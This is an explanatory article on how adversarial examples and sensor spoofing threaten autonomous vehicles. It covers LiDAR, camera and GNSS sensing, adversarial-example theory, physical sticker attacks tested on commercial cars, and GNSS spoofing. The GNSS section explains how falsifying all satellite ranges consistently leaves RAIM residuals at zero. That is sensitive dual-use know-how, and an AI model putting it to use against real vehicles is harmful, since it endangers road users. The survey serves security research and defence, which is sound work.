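# Sensor spoofing and adversarial examples as threats to learned driving and navigation

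## How a vehicle gets from physical signals to driving decisions

An autonomous vehicle drives or flies without a person at the controls. Sensors observe the surroundings, and software decides where to go. Neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of writing rule by rule, now make much of that decision. Two kinds of attack can deceive such a vehicle. An adversarial example is an input that a trained network gets wrong even though the input contains enough information for the right answer. The standard example is a stop sign with a few carefully designed stickers. Sensor spoofing means sending a sensor counterfeit signals that it treats as genuine, such as false satellite signals that put a truck on the wrong road. Both attacks can cause the same crash, and researchers often group them together, but they act on different parts of the vehicle. Following a single event from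 the street to the brakes is the easiest way to see which parts.

A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h will reach a stationary car 20 m ahead in about 1.4 seconds. Even hard braking, at 7 m/s², needs nearly 14 m, so the sensors and software have less than half a second to detect the car and start braking.

### From the scene to a reading

The scene, *w*, is the true state of the world around the vehicle, including the stopped car, the road, the weather and the vehicle's own position. The software has no direct access to *w*, but it has readings, *y*, the numbers that the sensors report. Without noise or attackers, *y* = *h*(*w*), where the sensor model *h* is the physical relation between a scene and the reading it produces.

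The scene reaches a sensor as a signal, which can be light, radio waves, sound, or a force. In the survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Yan, Shin and colleagues describe how a transducer turns the signal into a voltage, circuits amplify and filter it, and a converter digitizes it. Each component typically treats its input as valid, an arrangement they call a "chain of blind trust".

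LiDAR is the clearest example of *h*. The sensor fires a laser pulse, which hits the back of the stopped car and scatters some light back. If the round trip takes time τ and light travels at speed *c*, the distance is *R* = *c*τ/2. For a car 20 m away, the echo arrives after about 133 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and an error of ten nanoseconds would change the measured distance by 1.5 m. The sensor repeats this in many directions and reports a cloud of 3D points, some of which trace the car's rear.

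In the most common LiDAR design, a clock stops when the light on the detector rises above a threshold. Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, sets that threshold at five times the background noise and calculates that, even for the weakest echo the sensor can detect, the laser pulse rather than stray sunlight stops the clock 99.977% of the time. Because the calculation assumes random sunlight, it doesn't cover light that somebody sends on purpose. Other LiDARs emit a continuous beam whose frequency changes steadily, and work out the distance from the frequency difference between outgoing and returning light. According to Guo, background light and stray interference from other devices don't disturb these LiDARs.

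Automotive radar applies the same frequency method to radio waves. It also measures the Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by relative motion, which gives the closing speed directly. For the stopped car, that speed is 50 km/h. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) note in *SoK* that radar copes well with fog and rain. Its angular resolution is coarser than that of cameras and LiDAR, so it can detect that something solid is getting closer without showing its outline clearly.

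A camera only receives light. Each pixel records how much arrives from one direction, so the image shows the stopped car's shape, colour and brake lights but not its distance. Software has to infer the distance from cues such as apparent size, which are ambiguous. A 1.8 m wide car at 20 m fills the same width of the image as a 0.9 m wide picture of a car at 10 m, so the camera records practically the same thing in both cases. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin, 2026) calls depth errors from a single camera "silent", because a network can report the wrong depth with high confidence. It also argues that most of what a vehicle needs to drive safely, including the boxes around objects and the free space between them, is inferred rather than measured.

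Satellite navigation (GNSS, of which GPS is one system) supplies the vehicle's position. Each satellite broadcasts where it is and when it sent the message. The receiver compares the sending time with the arrival time to get a rough distance to each satellite. Because the receiver's clock is off by an unknown amount, it must solve for its position and clock error together, which takes at least four satellites.

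An inertial measurement unit, or IMU, measures acceleration and rate of turn. The software adds up these measurements to track how far the vehicle has moved since its last known position, so it can still estimate the vehicle's position in a tunnel where GNSS drops out. Measurement errors also add up, and a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² puts the estimated position off by 18 m after one minute.

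LiDAR and radar are active sensors, which emit a signal and measure what comes back. Cameras, GNSS receivers and IMUs are passive and measure whatever reaches them. The difference matters for security because an active sensor can, in principle, compare an echo with the signal it sent, while a camera has nothing comparable to check against. *A Survey of Deep Learning-Based 3D Object Detection Methods for Autonomous Driving* uses another common classification, which groups GNSS receivers with IMUs because both describe the vehicle's own state. That grouping is sensible for engineering but a bit misleading for security, because an IMU responds to the vehicle's own motion, whereas a GNSS receiver depends on external radio signals that an outsider can imitate.

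### From the reading to the brakes

The software now has an image, a point cloud, some radar returns and a position, but it has not yet identified a car. A trained network, the learned function *f*, turns these readings into detections, positions or driving actions. Here, a good *f* turns *y* into something like "car, stationary, 20 m ahead, in this lane", or directly into "brake".

Which of the two it produces depends on the architecture. For more than two decades, the dominant design was the modular stack, which splits the task into separate stages (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*). Perception draws a box around the stopped car and labels it. Positioning places the vehicle in its lane on a map. Prediction forecasts that the car will probably stay where it is. Planning looks for a path that ends before the stopped car, and control applies the brakes to follow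 that path.

Each stage passes on a result that an engineer or a monitoring program can read. How much they can read depends partly on sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate. In what Khan and colleagues describe as late fusion, the camera and the LiDAR each produce their own detections before the software merges them, so a program can identify a car that only one of them detected. Early fusion combines the data before detection, so a program can no longer compare the sensors in the same way.

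The drawback of the modular stack is that each stage relies on the one before it. Iqbal and colleagues trace an example with no attacker, in which a camera slips one degree out of alignment with the LiDAR. This displaces objects sideways by about 35 cm at 20 m and 1.75 m at 100 m, and the software may match a pedestrian in the image to the wrong cluster of LiDAR points. The tracker then receives a measurement that looks consistent and reports a position with high confidence. The prediction stage extrapolates from that position, and the planner accepts a manoeuvre that is more dangerous than its safety limit allows.

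Errors don't always travel that far, though. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and stressed that a faulty reading matters only if it survives fusion and the later stages and changes the vehicle's physical behavior. Fooling a detector in a laboratory is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it first appears.

An end-to-end model is a network that engineers train as a whole to turn sensor readings into a planned path or control commands. A well-known example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that it replaced the whole stack from camera input to the vehicle's actuators with a single network. In its purest form, an end-to-end model need not explicitly represent a fact such as "there is a car 20 m ahead" at any stage. Whether the vehicle brakes depends on millions of internal numbers that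 nobody can read directly.

Few current designs are that pure. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the term "end-to-end" has become overloaded, since many influential systems under that name keep structured results inside, such as maps of occupied space or lists of candidate objects. These systems are end-to-end because training shapes all their parts around the final driving behaviour. The robotaxi company Waymo uses a similar design. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), training signals pass through the whole model from output to input, but the model also outputs explicit objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout, partly so that software can check them during the drive. A separate onboard layer then checks each proposed path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully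 Autonomous Miles* (2026) says these checks cover physical limits and traffic laws, and calls the layer "non-negotiable".

Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo instead produces text that a person can inspect. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the model takes in camera images and the vehicle's recent motion, then writes a short chain of causes for its driving decision. A second component then generates acceleration and curvature values, which become a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports further training to keep the written reasons consistent with the driving. However, the second component uses the first component's internal state as well as its sentences, so the text does not reveal everything that shaped the path.

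All these inspection points are limited by their reliance on sensor readings. A box marked "car, 20 m" and a sentence about braking for a stopped car both derive from *y*. A check on the planned path compares it with an estimate of the scene that also comes from readings, so whether the check detects a deception depends on where the deception entered the system.

### Where deception can enter

Whether a vehicle is secure depends on who is attacking it. Security researchers therefore use a threat model to specify what an attacker wants, knows, can change and can sustain.

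An attacker might want to hide a stopped car, so that the vehicle hits it, or to make a car appear on an empty road, so that the vehicle brakes hard and the driver behind runs into it. A white-box attacker knows the target's internal workings and a black-box attacker doesn't, but these terms don't specify which part of the target is known. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, observe that someone who attacks the sensors needs to know the hardware but can know nothing about the networks behind it. Yan and colleagues assume an attacker who can't touch the victim's sensor but can obtain and study a similar one.

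Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, state the usual assumption that an attacker can alter the surroundings or interfere with the sensors, but has no access to the vehicle's settings and no malicious software on board. The attack's duration also matters. A sensor that reports ten times a second delivers about 14 readings while the vehicle covers the 20 m, and software that tracks objects over time may ignore a car that appears in only one of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore grade attacks by continuity, from those that work for a single frame to those that work in every frame, and reserve the top grade for attacks that succeed in at least 90% of frames.

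With the chain from *w* to *y* to the output laid out, there are two places where a deception can enter.

One point of attack lies between the scene and the sensor reading. The attacker adds signals, so *y* no longer equals *h*(*w*) and every later stage works from a false reading. Encryption inside the car can protect the digital link between a sensor and a computer, but as *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) points out, it cannot authenticate the measurement itself.

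The other lies between the reading and the output, where an attack can succeed even if the sensor works correctly. If somebody puts a sticker on a stop sign, the sticker becomes part of *w*, the camera photographs it accurately, and *f* produces the wrong output. Yan and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of sensor attacks. Their example is a hairdryer pointed at a thermometer. The air around the thermometer really is hot, so the reading is correct. Xu and colleagues, however, list stickers under "camera spoofing", which makes sense for a catalogue of ways to mislead a vehicle but makes it less clear which component failed.

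Spoofing also differs from jamming, in which an attacker overwhelms a sensor so that it loses information, without presenting a chosen false scene. Shining a strong light into a camera is jamming, and so is flooding a GNSS receiver with radio noise. Xu and colleagues exclude jamming from their survey because it gives the attacker little control over what the vehicle does and is generally easy to detect. That seems right as a rule, but a loss of information isn't always obvious. Deng and colleagues describe an experiment in which a strong light source stopped a LiDAR from perceiving objects in that direction. Software that treats missing points as open road would drive on. A spoofer, by contrast, can make a nonexistent car appear at a chosen distance, with no gap in the data to raise suspicion.

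It is unclear whether defending the sensor also helps protect *f*, or vice versa. Even if no sticker could fool *f*, counterfeit echoes might still make a car appear on an empty road. A sensor that rejected every counterfeit signal might still leave *f* just as easy to fool with a sticker.

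## Adversarial examples as errors of a learned function

The sticker on the stop sign is the best-known adversarial example, but most research deals with a simpler case that is easier to measure. A researcher takes a reading *y* that a network classifies correctly, adds a small change δ, and checks whether the output goes wrong. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the usual definition. The altered reading *y* + δ is an adversarial example if

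‖δ‖ ≤ ε and *f*(*y* + δ) ≠ *f*(*y*),

while the right answer stays the same. Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the limit on it. One common measure of size is the largest change to any single pixel. An ordinary digital image has 255 steps between black and white, so ε = 8/255 lets an attacker make every pixel up to eight steps lighter or darker. Other measures add up the change across the whole image or count the altered pixels.

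An adversarial example must change the network's output without changing the right answer. Otherwise, replacing a stop sign with a speed-limit sign would count as fooling the network. Nobody has a formula for the right answer to a photograph, so researchers keep the allowed change, ε, small and assume that the right answer stays the same. Stevinson and colleagues built an artificial task with such a formula. When the network had enough internal dimensions to represent every class separately, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that flipped the output also flipped the right answer. A trained network can therefore be free of these errors, at least in a toy setting.

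### How tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy worked out why changes too small to notice can have a large effect. Their argument starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results.

Suppose such a classifier takes in 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a score above zero means "stop sign". A photograph of a stop sign scores 0.30. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 1/255, the smallest step the image format can record, and lightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.00004, but all 10,000 together lower it by about 0.39, to −0.09, and the classifier reports no stop sign.

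In general, the score moves by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of pixels. With 100 pixels instead of 10,000, the same attack would lower the score by only 0.004. Random changes of the same size to all 10,000 pixels would typically shift the score by about 0.004 too, because they mostly cancel out, so a classifier can work well with a noisy camera and still fail badly under this attack.

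Goodfellow and colleagues ran this attack on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They used a much larger change, 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, but people can still read the digits.

### Why networks make these errors

An attacker who can't inspect a vehicle's software usually designs the attack on a different network and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the vehicle's network. The main explanations of adversarial examples differ on when to expect transfer, so they matter in practice for driving.

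Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail for the same reason as linear classifiers, because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. On this view, an attack should transfer whenever two networks have learned similar weights. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of near-linearity. An image and its adversarial version lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. This seems to rule out the simplest version of the linear explanation, though small coordinated changes can still add up in a network that isn't linear.

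Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to the data. Training rewards a network for correct answers, so it learns any pattern that helps, whether or not people can perceive it. They define a feature as a function φ that turns an image *y* into a number. With two classes, *c* = +1 and *c* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *c* × φ(*y*) over the data is above zero, meaning that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A feature that is useful but not robust helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

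The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" slightly altered each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, so that a network put it in a wrong class. Each image was then relabelled with that class, so to a person the pictures simply had the wrong labels. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, against 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so anything a person could recognise pointed consistently to the wrong answer. The new network still reached 43.7%. It could only have learned this from the tiny changes, so those changes must contain patterns that predict the class of ordinary images.

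This explains transfer, since two networks trained on similar data will pick up many of the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. The designs that learned the most from them were the ones the original attacks fooled most often.

Researchers have not settled what these patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful in the way natural image features are. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples exploit no such pattern.

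Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common "adversarial bugs" are, meaning adversarial examples that exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights. They trained copies of one network from different random starting points and checked whether an attack on one copy also shifted the outputs of the others. When the attacker could change each pixel by three steps out of 255, about 40% of successful attacks barely affected the other copies. At eight steps, the share fell to 0.2%. After a random flip, crop, small rotation or colour shift, about 86% of a set of attacks designed not to transfer went back to the correct class, while 95% of ordinary attacks kept working. These results come from small images, but they suggest that such bugs are a poor basis for attacking a moving car, whose view changes constantly.

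A newer explanation attributes adversarial examples to superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, as networks usually do. One common image classifier, for example, separates 1,000 classes using only 512 numbers. The concepts have to overlap, so activating one partly activates others, and an attacker can exploit this overlap. Stevinson and colleagues found that an attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also suppressed "horse" and strengthened "ship". In their toy networks, the rate at which attacks transferred between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as the training data forced the networks to arrange their concepts in the same way.

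*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggests that superposition may be the main cause. Stevinson and colleagues make the more limited claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. Their claim seems right, because the explanations are mostly compatible. The data could supply the fragile patterns while superposition determines which of them an attacker can trigger easily. All the explanations imply that whether an attack transfers between two networks depends on how similar they are. Carmakers train their own networks on their own data, so whether an attack designed elsewhere works on a given car needs to be measured.

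### Stickers, posters and shapes

A physical attacker can change the scene, *w*, but can't edit the camera's pixels. If the attacker puts a patterned sticker on a stop sign, the camera still records the sign correctly, so the error is in *f*.

The same reasoning applies to shapes. If somebody leaves an oddly shaped object in the road, a LiDAR measures its surface correctly, so a detector that misses the object has made an error on an accurate point cloud.

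A limit on brightness steps makes little sense for a sticker, which can be any colour. The attacker is constrained by the size of the sticker, what a printer can reproduce and, above all, the car's movement. A sign is four times as wide in the image at 10 m as at 40 m, and the angle, light and blur change as the car approaches, so a pattern tuned to one photograph may fail in the next.

Designers therefore search for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views, a method called Expectation over Transformation. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes the core of this method as choosing the patch *p* that minimises the average of *L*(*p*, *s*) over random views *s*, where *L* is low when the network makes the error the attacker wants.

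A good average success rate can still conceal failure at some distances. In one of their simulations, a patch designed for a wide range of distances hid a stop sign in 52% of cases overall. It worked almost every time beyond 25 m and closer than 5 m, but almost never between 10 and 20 m. A vehicle needs to detect the sign at only some of those distances to stop.

### How much freedom a real attacker has

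A sticker that everybody can see already breaks the rule that the change must be tiny. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attacker would ever obey that rule. They distinguished five levels of freedom, which look roughly like this in driving:

- Indistinguishable change: the attacker gets an existing input and may alter it only so slightly that nobody can tell, for example by a few brightness steps across a camera image.
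- Content-preserving change: the alteration can be obvious as long as the content survives, as with large stickers on a stop sign that people still recognise.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker can make anything from scratch if it looks ordinary to people, such as an advertisement beside the road.
- Content-constrained input: the input must contain something in particular but can otherwise look like anything. An obstacle that has to block the lane is one case.
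- Unconstrained input: anything goes.

More than fifty papers on defences had assumed something close to the first level, with a randomly chosen starting image and a small ε. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing example of a real system whose attacker needed an indistinguishable change. Somebody who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Both methods work from every angle and in any light, and require no knowledge of machine learning.

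They also argued that ε is a bad measure of what people notice. Moving a whole image sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, yet it usually counts as a large change. Resistance to small changes also didn't protect against larger ones. They tested the handwritten-digit classifier with the best defence against small changes at the time on images where they had altered only the background, so that the digits stayed readable. The defence failed completely. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle produced an error after a median of six tries.

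The knocked-down sign is a good argument about attackers, but it isn't an adversarial example in the sense used here. If the sign is lying face down in the grass, the camera image no longer contains the information that the vehicle must stop. A network that reports no stop sign is then correct, and no improvement to *f* would help. (A map that records the sign might.)

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author who had also led the 2014 work on linear classifiers, added a dissenting passage to the paper. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than whether they are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models. He also defended research on small changes as basic science that might help security later.

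This reply is partly convincing, because a bag over a stop sign affects one junction until somebody removes it, whereas thousands of people could print a pattern that reliably fooled a widely used network. Stealth matters too. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes images that look like company logos or graffiti to people but that networks classify as traffic signs. Such an image could go on a T-shirt or the back of a car without attracting much attention. But this attack belongs to the third level, and ε does not apply to it because there is no original sign to compare the image with. The replies give decent reasons to study adversarial examples in driving, but no reason to assume that the attacker will stay within eight brightness steps. Two defences, adversarial training and formal certificates, usually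 rely on some such limit.

### Whether patches affect whole vehicles

Goodfellow's point about repeatable errors depends on whether these patterns work on actual vehicles. A detector that misses a sign in 70% of frames is not necessarily dangerous, because a car bases its driving decisions on more than one frame.

Wang and colleagues tested this in 2023. They printed stop signs carrying attacks from earlier papers, filmed them along a real road from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. They then removed detections at those rates in a driving simulator that included object tracking, planning and control. None of the five combinations of attack and detector made the simulated car run the stop sign in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph, although the most effective combination had hidden the sign in 71% of frames.

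The attacks worked at the wrong distances to keep the car from braking for the sign. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 m to brake. One attack had an overall success rate of 53%, but the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 m, so the tracker had the sign in memory before the car had to brake.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the distances at which the car could still stop, the rate of violations rose from zero to about 70% on average. The original result also depended on hard braking. With gentler braking and a different tracker setting, one of the old attacks succeeded in half its runs at 35 mph. In the pedestrian tests, an existing T-shirt pattern led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs without any redesign. The simulator also removed detections at random, whereas real misses probably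 come in streaks, which would make the tracker more likely to lose the sign. The detectors, three versions of YOLO and one Faster R-CNN, are now old, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but the finding that distance matters doesn't depend on them.

Commercial cars are a harder target because their software is secret. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier, but a single success is little evidence about cars in general. Much of the team behind the simulator study then ran a broader test, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the US. On the roof of a car park, they drove the cars at 5 mph towards stop signs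 and 25 mph signs, using three published attacks that they had designed on two openly available detectors. They tested 30 combinations, three times each.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Unaltered signs recognised | 100% |
| Combinations in which the attack had no effect | 28 of 30 |
| Combinations in which it worked in all three runs | 2 of 30 |
| Overall success rate | 6.67% |
| Average transfer rate in the original papers | 51.6% |

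Both successes involved the same car's recognition of stop signs. One used an attack whose original paper reported a transfer rate of only 18.9%, while the attack with the best published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car. Published transfer rates therefore predicted very little, as one would expect if transfer depends on how similar two networks are.

Three runs are too few to say much about any one combination, since an attack that works a third of the time would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. But 84 failures in 90 runs make it very unlikely that these attacks work on commercial cars in general. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That seems high, because they count every car of a brand based on one model.

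Memory may be part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still registered the sign. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work every time the car could detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign has to work only once. If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides it 90% of the time succeeds on all ten in only 35% of approaches. An attack that creates a false sign just 10% of the time succeeds at least once in 65% of them. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results with memory included, some hiding attacks that had reported success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded 6.6% of the time or less, even when the attacker knew the network's internal workings.

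They tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so the greater danger from false signs was a prediction, though it now has some support. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack*, the 2025 work on logos and graffiti, reports that its attacks transfer strongly to the sign recognition of two leading vehicle brands. Signs are also an unusually easy target, because their meaning is in the printing, which a camera can read and a radar can't. The tests on signs don't measure how hard it is to hide a solid object from a vehicle that also carries LiDAR.

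Evidence about whole vehicles is still scarce compared with that about single networks. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) narrowed their search to 1,125 papers, of which 21 were highly relevant to failures of the vehicle itself. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the 2023 simulator result as a main reason for testing on real hardware, where each wrong output changes how the vehicle moves and therefore what its camera records next.

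## Sensor spoofing as a false but physically possible scene

Unlike a sticker on a stop sign, a spoof makes the sensor reading itself false. That alone doesn't make the attack dangerous, because fairly simple software can reject an implausible reading, such as a satellite receiver suddenly placing a car in the middle of a lake. A spoof is much harder to reject when its readings match what the sensor would report in a different but physically possible scene.

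### How a false signal enters a sensor

Yan and colleagues model a sensor as a chain of components, each of which picks up some noise. With that noise included, the reading is *y* = *h*(*w*, *n*), where *n* lists the noise at each component. An attacker adds a signal *a* at one or more of them:

*y* = *h*(*w*, *n* + *a*).

The attack therefore enters by the same route as noise, but the attacker chooses *a* to bring *y* close to a desired value, *ŷ*. The attack is more effective when the remaining gap between *y* and *ŷ* is smaller.

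The attacker needs information to choose *a*, which in the model depends on *ŷ*, the sensor's design, the real signal reaching the sensor and, for some attacks on active sensors such as LiDAR, the signal the sensor sent out. The real signal matters because the interference adds to it. Suppose an accelerometer would correctly report 2 m/s² and the attacker wants it to report 5. In the simplest case, the interference must contribute 3. An attacker who wrongly assumes that the car isn't accelerating will contribute 5, and the sensor will report 7.

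Yan and colleagues count an attack as spoofing if it produces measurements that seem legitimate but are wrong. Sound can spoof a sensor or just jam it, as when a strong tone makes a drone's gyroscope output look random. In another experiment, researchers steered a toy car by using sound to give false acceleration readings to the motionless phone that served as its remote control.

Xu and colleagues define spoofing by its effect on the whole vehicle: false data enter a sensor, the software estimates the wrong state, and the vehicle does something dangerous. The state includes the vehicle's position and speed, and the obstacles, lanes and lights around it. From 71 papers, they derived 103 combinations of sensor and software function that a spoofer could exploit. Earlier work had demonstrated only 26 of them. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), who include two creators of the 2020 sensor model,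 describe the understanding of sensor hardware weaknesses as fragmented.

Neither definition requires the false reading to agree with anything else. A coherent spoof has to meet that extra condition.

### What makes a spoof coherent

Take a set of sensors and a period of time. A spoof is coherent for that set and period if there is a physically possible scene *w*′, different from the true scene *w*, such that for every sensor *i* in the set and every moment *t* in the period

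*y*ᵢ(*t*) = *h*ᵢ(*w*′(*t*)) + *e*ᵢ(*t*),

where the error *e*ᵢ(*t*) is no larger than the sensor's normal noise.

A single *w*′ has to account for all the readings. If a LiDAR reports a car 20 m ahead while the camera shows an empty road, each reading fits some possible scene, but no ordinary scene produces both. The scene must also change over time in a physically possible way, so a car can't move from the left lane to the right lane in a hundredth of a second.

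Whether a spoof is coherent depends on the sensors and the period considered, so calling it "coherent" means little unless both are specified. The same attack can be coherent for a GNSS receiver over one second but incoherent over a minute, or incoherent as soon as compass readings are also considered.

Coherence can fail within a single reading, over time, between sensors, or when the vehicle itself moves.

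### Within one reading: satellite ranges

Satellite navigation is the easiest case to work through, because *h* is a short equation. Tippenhauer, Pöpper and colleagues, in *On the Requirements for Successful GPS Spoofing Attacks*, write the measured range to satellite *i* as

*R*ᵢ = |*S*ᵢ − *L*| + *c*δ,

where *S*ᵢ is the satellite's position, *L* the receiver's position, δ the error of the receiver's clock and *c* the speed of light. The receiver has to find four unknowns, the three coordinates of *L* and δ. With only four satellites, it can nearly always find a position and clock error that fit the ranges exactly, even if one range is false. A fifth satellite provides the first real check. The receiver looks for the best overall fit, and the difference between each measured range and the fitted one is that satellite's residual.

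A car on a straight road is a simpler example. One satellite is low in the sky behind the car, one is low ahead and one is directly overhead. There are only two unknowns, the car's position along the road and its clock error, so three satellites give one more range than needed. If the car moves forward by *x* metres, the range to the satellite behind grows by *x*, the range to the one ahead shrinks by *x*, and the range to the one overhead hardly changes. A clock error adds the same amount to all three ranges.

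If an attacker lengthens only the range behind by 90 m, the calculated position shifts 45 m forward, but the three ranges no longer agree. Falsifying all three ranges can produce the same wrong position while keeping them consistent.

| Change in metres | Behind | Ahead | Overhead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One false range | +90 | 0 | 0 |
| Best fit: 45 m forward, clock error worth 30 m | +75 | −15 | +30 |
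| Residuals | +15 | +15 | −30 |
| Three false ranges | +75 | −15 | +30 |
| Best fit: 45 m forward, clock error worth 30 m | +75 | −15 | +30 |
| Residuals | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Receivers in civil aviation have long used such a check, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). It raises an alarm when the root mean square of the residuals exceeds a threshold. With the single false range, the root mean square is 21 m, so a threshold of 10 m would trigger an alarm. With three matching false ranges, it is zero, so no threshold would trigger one.

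RAIM can also miss a single false range if the error is small enough. With the same 10 m threshold, the attacker could lengthen the range to the satellite behind the car by 42 m and move the calculated position by 21 m without an alarm. Inside GNSS's *GPS EASY Suite II* calls this a missed detection, meaning that the position error exceeds the tolerated limit while the residual stays below the threshold. The effect also depends on which satellite's range is false. Falsifying only the range to the overhead satellite would produce residuals without moving the calculated position along the road. Navipedia's *RAIM Fundamentals* (2011), an introduction on a satellite navigation reference site, explains more generally that a one-metre error might shift the position by two metres for one satellite and by half a metre for another.

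These checks were meant to detect faults rather than attacks. According to Navipedia, aviation versions usually assume that at most one satellite is faulty, because several independent failures at once are very unlikely. That assumption is a poor one when an attacker can generate every signal. Engineers have extended RAIM to several simultaneous faults, but no test based on residuals can detect false ranges that all fit the same position. Psiaki and Humphreys leave the basic check out of their survey of defences in *GNSS Spoofing and Detection* because they consider it too weak against modern spoofers.

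Cruder attacks usually produce inconsistent ranges. Random errors in the ranges to eight satellites will almost certainly leave large residuals, because there are four more ranges than unknowns. If the attacker falsifies only five of the eight, the three genuine ranges will usually not fit the rest.

In a replay attack, the attacker records all the satellite signals at one antenna and rebroadcasts them. The resulting ranges agree with one another because they come from a real scene. The receiver calculates the position of the recording antenna, and the extra delay, which is the same for every satellite, appears as a clock error. Each reading can therefore be coherent on its own, and an inconsistency appears only when the receiver compares it with earlier readings.

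### Over time

When a replay starts, the calculated position jumps to the recording antenna and the receiver's clock falls behind. More elaborate replays can delay each satellite's signal separately to produce other positions. But a replay can only make signals arrive late, so every measured distance to a satellite gets longer. Psiaki and Humphreys explain that the receiver must then calculate a time that is too early, a position further from the satellites (which for a car usually means underground), or both. If the minimum delay is large enough, at least one of these errors will appear as a sudden jump. The same constraint limits attacks on encrypted signals, because an attacker without the key can delay them but not freely invent them.

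Psiaki and Humphreys also describe a yacht test that failed this requirement. The false signals took the yacht's calculated speed above 900 knots and its altitude to 23 km below sea level, on a course that passed beneath Italy and then Sicily. The yacht couldn't exceed 16 knots, and the crew easily detected the attack. A set of ranges can fit a point deep under Italy as well as a point at sea, so the false position was absurd only in light of the yacht's known speed and earlier positions.

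To avoid detection, a spoofer must therefore move the false position away from the true one no faster than a real vehicle's motion or normal instrument errors could explain. The clock error must also grow slowly enough to be plausible for the receiver's type of clock. The maximum rates depend on what else the vehicle measures. Gradual drift of this kind is the main difficulty for inertial checks on GNSS.

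### Across sensors

Each additional sensor adds a measurement that the false scene must match. On a ship, a magnetic compass limits the headings that a false GNSS track can plausibly imply. On a car, the track must also agree with the wheel speeds, the IMU, and the camera and LiDAR views of the street.

An attacker can sometimes falsify several sources together. In *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) manipulated the satellite and Wi-Fi signals that a phone uses to find its position. Both sources then pointed to the same false place, and so did the combined position. A defence that trusts Wi-Fi and uses it to check the satellite position would fail here. Their defence compares positions calculated from many subsets of satellite, network and motion data. It improved detection accuracy by up to 62% over the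 methods they compared it with, but it assumes that the attacker can't remove every genuine signal. The experiment used phones, and a car with cameras and LiDAR checks its position against much more than radio signals.

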